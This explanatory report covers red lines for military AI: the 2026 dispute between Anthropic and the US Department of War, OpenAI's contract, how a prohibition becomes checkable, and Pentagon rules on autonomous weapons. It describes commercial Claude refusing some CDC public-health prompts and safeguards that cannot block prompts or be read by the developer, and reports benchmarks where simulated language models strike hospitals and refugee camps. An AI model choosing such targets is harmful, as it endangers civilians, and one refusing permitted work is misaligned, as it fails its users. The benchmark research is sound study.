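# Red lines for military AI: how they are defined, checked and decided

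## What red lines are and how AI models reach the military

A red line for military AI is a use that a developer or government says it will not allow, whatever the benefit. The debate is mostly about weapons that select and engage targets without a human operator, and mass surveillance of a country's own population. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea, which is older than AI, to international humanitarian law (the law that governs armed conflict), arms control, and the ethics of absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however good the result.

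The question became pressing once armed forces adopted large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can write, analyse and, with access to software tools, carry out tasks by themselves. Unlike a missile, a language model has no fixed purpose. The same model can summarise a supply report, sort intercepted messages or help rank targets, and its developer may never learn how it is being used. Developers therefore write limits on use, and governments that want the models have to accept the limits or contest them. In early 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, had a public dispute over two such limits with the US Department of War, the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025.

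Anthropic forbids the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons, its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists three red lines in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026): no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

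### Red lines, preferences, thresholds and bans

Red lines have no settled definition, as Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) noted in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The working definition they gave 166 experts was model capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of safeguards. That definition fits the military case badly because it leaves out how people use the model. Anthropic, for example, doesn't object to Claude being able to piece together a person's movements from scattered records, but it does object to a customer using Claude to do this to Americans in bulk. A wider definition works better here. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on both how AI systems behave and how people use them.

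Limits on an AI system's behaviour and limits on its use are enforced differently. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, explains that a limit on behaviour constrains the system itself, so a regulator can demand proof of good design before release. A limit on use constrains people and is usually enforced by penalising them after they break it. The military red lines are mostly limits on use, and no laboratory test of a model can show what a customer will later do with it. The Forum's list of candidate red lines also leaves the military question open, since it would bar AI systems from physically attacking humans "except (possibly)" in regulated military applications that comply with the laws of war.

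A developer will trade away a preference for a good enough contract, but not a red line. Bargaining tends to reveal which restrictions are red lines. In autumn 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them, so those were preferences, however firmly it had worded them. It kept two, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if those two were unacceptable.

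A red line also differs from a risk threshold, which sets how much expected harm is too much. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the general form: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A company that exceeds the limit can add safeguards until it is back under. Safeguards can't make it acceptable to cross a red line, at least on the strict view of Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), which reserves the term for harms inherent in a system's purpose.

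On that strict view, only one of Anthropic's two lines qualifies. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and a better model would not remove that objection. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's systems are too unreliable and lack proper guardrails. Anthropic offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. The weapons line could therefore be lifted if the systems became reliable enough and had proper guardrails, which makes it similar to a capability threshold (a level of ability at which a developer's obligations change). It can still work as a red line until then, provided Anthropic makes no exception for a particular weapon or battle. The record is unclear on whether it would. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, stated in a court declaration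 that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders spoke of the department calling the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its red lines. If they meant it as Michael reports, that line was at the time a default with a waiver procedure.

A legal ban binds everyone in the jurisdiction and the state enforces it, whereas a developer's red line binds only customers who agreed to it. Legislators can turn a red line into a ban, as the European Union's AI Act did for social scoring in civilian life. But the two only partly overlap, and the Anthropic dispute concerned the company's red lines against lawful uses. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic described its demands as two exceptions to the *lawful* use of Claude. Had it wanted to forbid only illegal acts, it would have had no reason to object to a clause permitting "any lawful use".

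### From the developer to the military user

The developer trains the model and sometimes makes a special version for government customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* introduced a set of models that the company built using feedback from government agencies. One selling point is that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

Next, someone has to host the model on a network cleared for classified information. The Pentagon grades computing environments by Impact Level. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified material, and Level 6 covers information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Few companies have Level 6 accreditation, so a model developer usually provides its model through one that does. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir,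 a data-analysis firm with a large defence business, announced that Claude was available inside Palantir's AI platform. Palantir hosts the platform in its own Level 6 environment, which runs on Amazon Web Services' cloud.

Under this arrangement, the military's contract may be with Palantir or another prime contractor (the firm that deals directly with the government), so the developer's terms reach the military indirectly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the firms that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for military work were the department's "platform partners".

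According to the same order, cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model at the handover with prompts that mimic real tasks, and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it must train a new model and deliver that as a replacement.

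Military staff and contractors then build applications on top of the models. In July 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) said it was embedding commercial models in systems where personnel already keep their data, including Maven Smart System, a platform for battlefield information. It also wanted "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps with little prompting. By May 2026, the Department of War reported, 1.3 million of its people had used GenAI.mil, its official AI platform, and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there in five months. It announced at the same time that eight companies, not including Anthropic, would put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined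 Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil in September.

With numbers like these, a developer cannot realistically approve each use individually. It can prohibit whole classes of use in advance, or it can install a system to monitor use.

### Where a limit can sit

A limit on military use can be built into the model's training or screening software, or written into the usage policy, the contract, military policy or law. Its location determines who can remove it and whether it works when the customer does not cooperate.

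The earliest way to set limits is in training. A developer can train a model to decline certain requests, and it will keep this training on whatever network hosts it. But the refusals are imprecise and can block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model usable for public-health work. Special versions avoid this problem through looser training, so public descriptions of a model may not apply to the military's version. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about Claude's "constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave. The constitution covers "mainline, general-access" models, and Anthropic told *Time* that models for the US military would not necessarily have the same one.

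Screening software checks what goes into a model and what comes out. Its effect depends on who runs it. On commercial Claude, Anthropic's safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the software only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Under its agreement with the department, OpenAI instead serves its models only from the cloud, runs and updates its own classifiers (programs that flag or block prohibited uses), and has security-cleared staff involved. The company also says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack, the technical safeguards around a model, from its training to refuse to the programs that screen its inputs and outputs.

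A developer sets out its limits in a usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for the general public is far stricter than its two red lines. It forbids customers to build software for targeting or fire control, to track people without their consent, or to use Claude for battlefield management. But it lets Anthropic tailor the restrictions for a government customer, and Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what the company weighs: how suitable the model is for the task, the agency's legal powers, the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards in place, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. In December 2025 that page gave foreign intelligence analysis as its example of a permitted exception and said that the ban on "malicious cyber operations" remained. The district court found that by January 2026 the version of the policy for Pentagon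 work allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic may not regard a lawful military operation as malicious, but an outsider would have struggled to infer that from the page.

A usage policy binds a customer only through a contract. For Claude Gov, the court called the limits on the department "purely contractual". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. OpenAI wrote its limits into the agreement itself, which permits "all lawful purposes" and adds clauses on weapons and surveillance. OpenAI says it can terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms.

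Military policy and law apply whether or not a developer draws red lines. The most important policy for weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapon systems, which the department can rewrite. Law is harder to change because that takes Congress or the courts, and it covers every supplier. OpenAI's contract relies on both, citing the directive, the Fourth Amendment and the main surveillance statutes. The company says these citations refer to the rules as they stand today, so the contract would stay as strict if the rules were later loosened.

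The two companies protected similar red lines by different means. Anthropic's policy explicitly prohibited certain uses, but the company had almost no technical control over the model after delivering it. OpenAI agreed to a broader range of uses and kept technical control over its system.

### The dispute up to early March 2026

Most of these dates come from facts the district court recorded as undisputed. The sanction at the centre of the dispute is a supply-chain risk designation, a government finding that a supplier could compromise national security systems. It allows the Pentagon to exclude that supplier from contracts.

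| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | US defence and intelligence agencies begin to use Claude. |
| March 2025 | The department begins to use Claude Gov through partner platforms. |
| July 2025 | CDAO awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI receive awards with the same ceiling. |
| Autumn 2025 | In talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department demands that Anthropic drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic holds on to two. |
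| 9 January 2026 | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which the department buys AI services. |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and sets a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Failing agreement, the department will designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or else use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. |
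| 26 February | Amodei refuses in a public statement. |
| 27 February | More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announces the designation and forbids military contractors any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI reaches its own agreement with the department the same day. |
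| 28 February | OpenAI publishes its red lines and parts of the contract. |
| 2 March | OpenAI and the department add language on domestic surveillance. |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The letter reaches the company the next day. |

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February barred contractors from all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal letter of 3 March was narrower, excluding the company only from procurements that involve national security systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Negotiations continued, and on the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the remark "I think we are very close here".

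Anthropic went to court. The district court in California ruled largely in its favour in August 2026, but in a parallel case a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full appeals court was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably grant it.

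## Turning a prohibition into a test that can be checked

A prohibition can be checked if people who disagree about whether a use was justified can still agree on whether it broke the rule. Few proposed red lines for AI meet that condition. One proposal on the World Economic Forum's list would forbid AI systems to conduct "unauthorized and improper monitoring" of third parties. An inspector would first have to decide which monitoring is improper, a question the red line is supposed to settle in advance. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines by the end of 2026. The definitions of such thresholds are still largely qualitative, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

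Prohibitions are hard to turn into tests for two reasons. Words such as "autonomous" and "mass" clearly apply in some cases, but in others it is unclear whether they do. And even a clearly worded ban can't be checked if the forbidden act leaves no evidence that an outsider can inspect.

### The core and the edge of a rule

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) illustrated the language problem with a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the undoubted cases the core of the rule's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. There is always a penumbra, because people keep inventing things that resemble the standard case in some ways and differ from it in others. Logic can't settle these cases,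 so someone has to decide them and take responsibility for the decision. Hart thought a sound decision draws on some idea of what the law ought to be.

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, doubted that even the core of a rule's meaning was settled. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his counterexample, a truck in perfect working order that stands in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for.

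Military AI raises both problems. A drone that finds and attacks people with no operator in contact is in the core of any ban on autonomous weapons, while software that recommends a target for an officer to approve is in the penumbra. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles is more like Fuller's truck. The words of the ban cover it because it selects and engages targets by itself, but if the ban is meant to stop machines from choosing whom to kill, there is no obvious reason to prohibit the gun.

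When it is unclear whether a park rule covers a case, a judge eventually decides. On a classified network, the customer usually decides first, because the developer may not learn that the case arose. Vague wording therefore gives discretion to whoever can see the facts.

### Rules, standards and the price of precision

A drafter can work through doubtful cases beforehand by writing a rule, or leave them for later by writing a standard. A speed limit is a rule that fixes in advance what is forbidden, while "drive safely" is a standard that states an aim and leaves its application to a later decision. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards.

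Rules suit situations that come up often, because a rule is drafted once while a standard has to be interpreted at every decision. If a million people use a military AI platform, leaving each of them to work out what "appropriate" means takes a lot of time, and they will reach different answers. Writing a detailed rule could be wasted effort for a situation that may arise twice in ten years.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule they can easily apply to their own plans than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. That delay is especially harmful in war. A finding that an officer used too little judgment in approving a strike may change how the next officer behaves, but it can't help the people the strike killed.

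Precise rules also produce errors. A rule is over-inclusive when it forbids conduct that its purpose gives no reason to forbid, as when the ban on vehicles in the park keeps out an ambulance. It is under-inclusive when it permits conduct that its purpose gives reason to forbid. If the ban is meant to keep the park quiet, it fails to cover a loudspeaker, which is not a vehicle. Many rules are both at once. Extra detail can reduce these errors, though few soldiers would read forty pages of annexes. Kaplow treated the amount of detail as a separate choice from the choice between rule and standard. A ban on autonomous weapons could be a rule whether it took up one line or forty pages.

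### Repairing a simple clause

"AI shall not make lethal decisions" is closer to a slogan than to the contract clauses that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated. To be checkable, it would have to specify who is bound, which act is forbidden, which people or objects it protects, what threshold applies, what is exempt, and what evidence would show a breach.

The clause binds "AI", which cannot sign a contract or be held legally responsible. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, quotes the lawyer Marco Sassoli as saying that only human beings are "addressees" of international humanitarian law. Wording such as "The customer shall not use the model to make lethal decisions" would let the developer hold the customer to account. Since the military often gets a model through a contractor, the clause has to bind contractors too. It would still cover only one company's product,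 so a customer could use that model for everything except the lethal decision and buy another system for that.

The next problem is the phrase "make a decision", because nobody can directly observe a decision, whether by a machine or a person. "Choose a target or fire a weapon" is easier to check because it refers to events that a weapon system can record. But if a model ranks fifty targets and an officer always takes the top one, then under the new wording the officer chose the target and the model did not. Changing "choose" to "choose or recommend" would cover this case, but it may also forbid a model from flagging a suspicious vehicle for an analyst.

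Whether an attack is "lethal" is known only afterwards. A missile that hits a house kills nobody if the occupants happen to be out. A ban on attacks on people "or a place where people are likely to be" is better because it applies before anyone dies and still allows the military to shoot down uncrewed drones. This wording would not cover an attack on a remote, unstaffed pumping station that causes deaths from bad water weeks later. It also requires a judgement about what counts as "likely". The drafter could replace that word with a ten per cent probability, but the rule would then depend on an estimate that an inspector could hardly check.

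Many supporters of the clause would accept a strike that a person had properly approved, so the clause must specify what counts as proper approval. The usual phrase is "meaningful human control", but Drinkall notes that different groups promote competing definitions of it. A checkable version might require a named officer to approve each target after spending at least sixty seconds with the underlying data. Timing the approval would not show whether the officer was thinking. People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions and disregard information that contradicts them, and this automation bias is stronger under time pressure and a heavy workload. Sixty seconds might also be plenty for a lone tank in a desert but far too little for an apartment block.

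Some exceptions are easy to justify. A ship under attack from piloted aircraft may not have sixty seconds, and read literally, the clause could forbid a war game in which a model picks imaginary targets, which is how researchers study such models. But the customer can stretch any exception, and any armed force can interpret "defence" broadly. A short list of exceptions that both sides agree in advance weakens the rule less than a power to waive it on the day. With that power, the two sides would go back to bargaining over each hard case under pressure, as they would have in the arrangement Emil Michael described, in which the department would telephone Anthropic for permission.

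The last repair is to require a stored record of each approval and treat a missing record as a breach, so that an inspector does not have to prove that nobody approved the strike. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) surveys ways to check compliance with any rule that a drafter can specify in measurable properties of AI models, data and code. A log of approvals fits that description, unlike an officer's attention. The log helps only if someone outside the chain of command can read it, and arranging that access is a problem of monitoring rather than drafting.

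With all six repairs, the clause reads:

> Customers and their contractors may not use the model to select people, or a place where people are likely to be, as a weapon's target, or to fire a weapon at either, unless a named officer has approved that target after reviewing the underlying data for at least sixty seconds. This rule does not apply to the defence of a crewed ship or base against an attack under way, or to tests and simulations with no live weapon connected. In every other case, it is a breach if there is no stored record of the approval.

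The prohibition has grown from six words to more than ninety. An inspector could apply most of the new version but could not have applied the original. However, the new version would allow an officer to approve one target a minute for an eight-hour shift, a total of 480, and few people who liked the six-word version would be happy with that.

### For and against bright lines

A bright line is a rule simple enough that anyone with the basic facts can see whether someone has crossed it. Its supporters value it first because it resists gradual erosion. Under a standard, each new use may be only slightly worse than the last accepted one. After twenty steps, the customer may be doing something nobody would have approved at the start, and there was never an obvious moment to object.

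A precise rule can still erode. The sixty-second minimum is precise, but fifty-five seconds is almost the same, and so is fifty. "A person approves every target" holds up better because it has no slightly weaker version. If a single target goes through without a person's approval, the rule is plainly broken. A developer worried about erosion should therefore draw the line where the kind of act changes, if it can find such a place, and be wary of numerical limits.

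Bright lines are also easier to verify, which matters when the parties do not trust each other. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere about using AI systems to build better AI, not about war. The participants were split on whether red lines were a good idea. One, a former researcher at a leading AI company, called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule ignores context, which also means that nobody can use context to justify an exception.

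The objection to simple rules is that they can forbid good uses and miss harmful ones. A forecasting researcher in the same study said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that prompted it. A drafter who fears runaway AI progress might set the limit at a certain benchmark score. Anyone can check the score, but a harmless system might exceed it and a dangerous one might not. Some experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues described a similar trade-off, pointing out that the computing power used in training is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it, whereas weak evaluations make it hard to set thresholds for what a model can do. A limit on training compute would be even less closely tied to the risks of military use, because it gives no indication of whether a customer will connect the model to a weapon.

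How far this objection applies to war depends on the red line. Self-improvement has no clear beginning, and one participant said that even a compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, does a little optimisation. A missile strike happens at a known place and time, so a limit on who may order one can target the harm more directly than a limit on self-improvement can. Surveillance is harder to limit this way because it may consist of thousands of searches that are each unremarkable.

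Several participants preferred transparency to fixed limits. Five clearly favoured measures such as mandatory reporting, often unprompted, and one wanted monitoring so that people could "make informed decisions as things develop". The interviewers invited 182 people and did not sample at random, so the study is better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how many accept them. Reporting would have to work differently for military AI, since much of what the public would want to know is classified.

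The choice between a rule and a standard depends heavily on who will interpret the wording. If an independent body could examine each doubtful use, a standard would often be better, because it could allow justified exceptions, such as an ambulance in a park that bans vehicles. A developer that can't see the network its model runs on has no such body to rely on. For that developer, a limit that the customer can't quietly reinterpret will also ban some acceptable uses. This can do serious harm, since a ban that disables a working defence system could lead to the deaths of people the system would have protected. That is a good reason to have very few bright lines and to concentrate the drafting effort on those.

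### A benchmark for attacks on civilians

The law of war's principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only against military objectives and never against civilians. Drinkall tried to quantify that principle by measuring how often language models choose civilian targets in a simulated crisis.

Each simulation has six fictional nations, all run by the same model. On each of 14 turns, every nation chooses up to three actions from a list of 30, and a separate model summarises the results for the next turn. The scenario is the same air conflict each time, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Drinkall ran three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, ten times in each region, for a total of 90 simulations. Fifteen of the 30 actions are strikes. Five have military targets, five have civilian targets such as a hospital or a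 refugee camp, and five have "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and the military, such as a railway station.

The main measure, the Civilian Target Rate, is the number of strikes on civilian targets divided by the number of simulations. Drinkall treats anything above zero as a sign that a red line has been crossed. The Dual-use Target Rate is the same calculation for dual-use targets, which fall in the grey zone. Two further measures use an expected death toll for each type of civilian and dual-use target, averaged from three real attacks of the past decade. The expected toll is 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. One measure is the average expected toll per strike. The other takes the highest expected toll from a single strike in each simulation and averages it across all simulations.

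| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

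All three models chose civilian targets in some simulations, and their strikes became deadlier as the crisis went on. The number of civilian strikes per simulation differed by a statistically significant amount only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and it did not differ significantly by region. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the method will stay useful longer than the figures, which are a poor guide to the models an armed force would use now.

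The Civilian Target Rate is easy to check because the list of actions labels every target. A label such as "civilian hospital" removes the hardest part of distinction, which is working out from poor information what a building is and who is using it. The law has no separate category for dual-use targets. A railway station, for example, is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. The benchmark counts strikes on dual-use targets but cannot separate the lawful ones from the unlawful.

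The casualty figures also count no deaths from strikes on military targets, so a strike on an airbase next to a village adds nothing to the total. Yet the legal rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, is largely about such strikes. Average expected deaths per attack can also fall while the total rises. A model that attacks one hospital averages 210. If it then attacks nine bridges, the total rises to 255 and the average falls to 25.5. Drinkall presents the figures only as relative indicators, and acknowledges that the study had no baseline from human players and that its list of actions, half of which are strikes, may have encouraged aggression.

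*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, tests proportionality directly and uses 136 scenarios built from conflicts since 1945. Three experts in military law broke the legal principles down into checklists, which language models then used to grade the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave legally compliant recommendations in 92.0% of the instances where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Two of these models were also among the three graders, which is a reason for caution about the ranking, and all three models now have successors.

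The checklists turn a standard, "excessive" harm, into something closer to a rule. That makes the grading repeatable, but it also fixes the experts' reading of the law for every case. The scores don't come with a pass mark. For a red line it should be 100%, and no model reached that. A model's result also can't be assumed to hold for altered versions of it. When Li and colleagues compressed a small Llama model, as an army might to run it on equipment in the field, its compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. Refusal rates were a poor guide to compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1%, but Claude complied more often.

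### Who would notice a breach

A benchmark tests a model before anyone uses it, but a ban on a use also needs someone to detect when a customer breaks it. Lawmakers often leave out this detection step. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined laws, bills, guidance and strategies from places that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil. They excluded defence and national security, so their figures describe only civilian AI. There is little reason to expect better detection in the excluded areas, where many of the rules are unpublished.

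Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. About half of the 90 use-based prohibitions name a means of detecting a breach. The wording varies widely even among prohibitions that address the same concern. To keep AI under human control, ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates forbids systems to hurt or deceive people autonomously, while India's guidelines require a human to approve critical actions. An inspector could check for a missing approval much more easily than for an intention to deceive.

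Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify who would notice a breach. Most of the remainder rely on the regulated party to monitor itself or do not name a monitor. Only 14% of the remainder, or about eight prohibitions, name an outside monitor.

Of the 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 specify no means of detecting violations, a much higher share than among conditional bans. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to where absolute bans appear, typically in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputation to reveal violations. Conditional bans mostly belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors. A military red line that relied on complaints would be even weaker, because people under surveillance or attack seldom know which software was involved.

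## Where the line on autonomous weapons falls

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their models must not run autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon has had a written policy on such weapons since 2012. They mean different things by the term. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons either, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Four cases bring out the differences:

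- A warship's missile defence is in automatic mode. It fires at incoming missiles without asking anyone, while a sailor watches and can switch it off.
- An operator picks out a tank on a drone's video feed. Jamming then cuts the radio link, and the drone finds the same tank again and hits it.
- A commander sends a swarm of armed drones to search a ten-kilometre square for an hour and destroy any tank they find. Nobody approves the individual strikes.
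- Software proposes targets, and an operator approves each strike within a few seconds.

The companies' limits would apply to these cases only if the company's own model chose the target or guided the weapon, because neither company restricts anyone else's software. The missile defences on today's ships don't depend on language models.

### What the Pentagon calls autonomous

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, such as a ship's missile defence that selects and engages targets itself while a sailor stands ready to switch it off.

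A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, provided the operator keeps control over which targets it attacks. The drone that lost its radio link is still semi-autonomous because the operator had already chosen the tank. If it failed to find that tank and attacked another one, it would have selected a target itself and would be acting as an autonomous weapon.

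The swarm is autonomous because the directive's definition of a "specific target group" covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a type of tank. An order to destroy any tank in the area therefore leaves the selection to the drones. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm at a particular tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives, so the drones would have to hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. The directive does not settle whether the operator selected those tanks.

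The two definitions also overlap, because a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. For example, Anduril, a US defence company, makes Altius drones that can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm. According to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator still made the final decision on each attack. An inspector who examined only the drone could not tell which category it was in, and new orders could move it from one category to the other. The directive forbids commanders to make such a change without the approval that an autonomous weapon would need.

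Specialists disagree even about weapons already in use. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that appeared in 2025, as autonomous, and the drone can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that nobody has yet fielded a weapon that performs the whole task by itself, though the V2U comes closest. A few pages later, it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

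### Human judgment and human control

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment. In Kaplow's terms this is a standard, and the department has kept for itself the power to decide later what it means. A Senate defence bill from the summer of 2026 would have put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law for the planning of attacks, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* pointed out that the bill did not say what that judgment would look like either.

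Judgment is different from control. The commander who sends out the swarm may have studied the area for days, established that only enemy tanks are in it, and set the one-hour limit because a refugee column is due later. That takes a good deal of judgment, but once the drones leave, the commander may have no control over any single strike. The operator who approves a strike every few seconds has control over each one, because they can stop it, but has no time to judge whether the target is legitimate.

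The best argument for requiring judgment rather than control is that control can be useless or even harmful. A sailor who had to approve each shot at a volley of missiles would lose the ship. A control requirement could also reject a well-prepared commander who can't intervene after launch, while accepting an operator who has only seconds to decide. The argument for control is that conditions can change after the commander makes a judgment. Even if the commander's picture of the area was accurate at launch, the refugees may set out early, and somebody must then be able to call the drones back.

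The Department of Defense directive partly meets this objection. Autonomous weapons must complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if they can't, they must break off or get an operator's input. Their interfaces must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules limit what can go wrong after launch, but they don't require anyone to watch a particular attack.

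### Approval, exemptions and the waiver

Directive 3000.09 sets up a procedure for approving autonomous weapons and bans no category of them. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering (Emil Michael's post when he negotiated with Anthropic) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

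At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and comes with a plan for realistic testing. At the second, they check the test results. Operators must understand the interface, and engineers must be able to reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review the weapon both times. If the algorithms, targets or operating environment later change so much that the original approval no longer covers them, the reviews start again.

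The officials can approve a weapon that sometimes fails. The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking anything. It gives no figure for what is acceptable.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews, though they still go through ordinary procurement and legal checks:

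- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, or a staffed base, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment ("materiel")
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the field, again by firing only at equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

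The drone and the operator with seconds to decide come under the first exemption, and the ship's missile defence comes under the second. Only the swarm needs the senior reviews, and the deputy secretary can waive both in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not apply to mines, autonomous cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms.

The directive's text would allow a fully autonomous offensive weapon after two favourable reviews. Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise any such weapon, and knows of no report to the contrary. That may well be true in practice. Outsiders can't check how the reviews have gone, because the department has said little about which weapons went through them, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

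### The update ordered in June 2026

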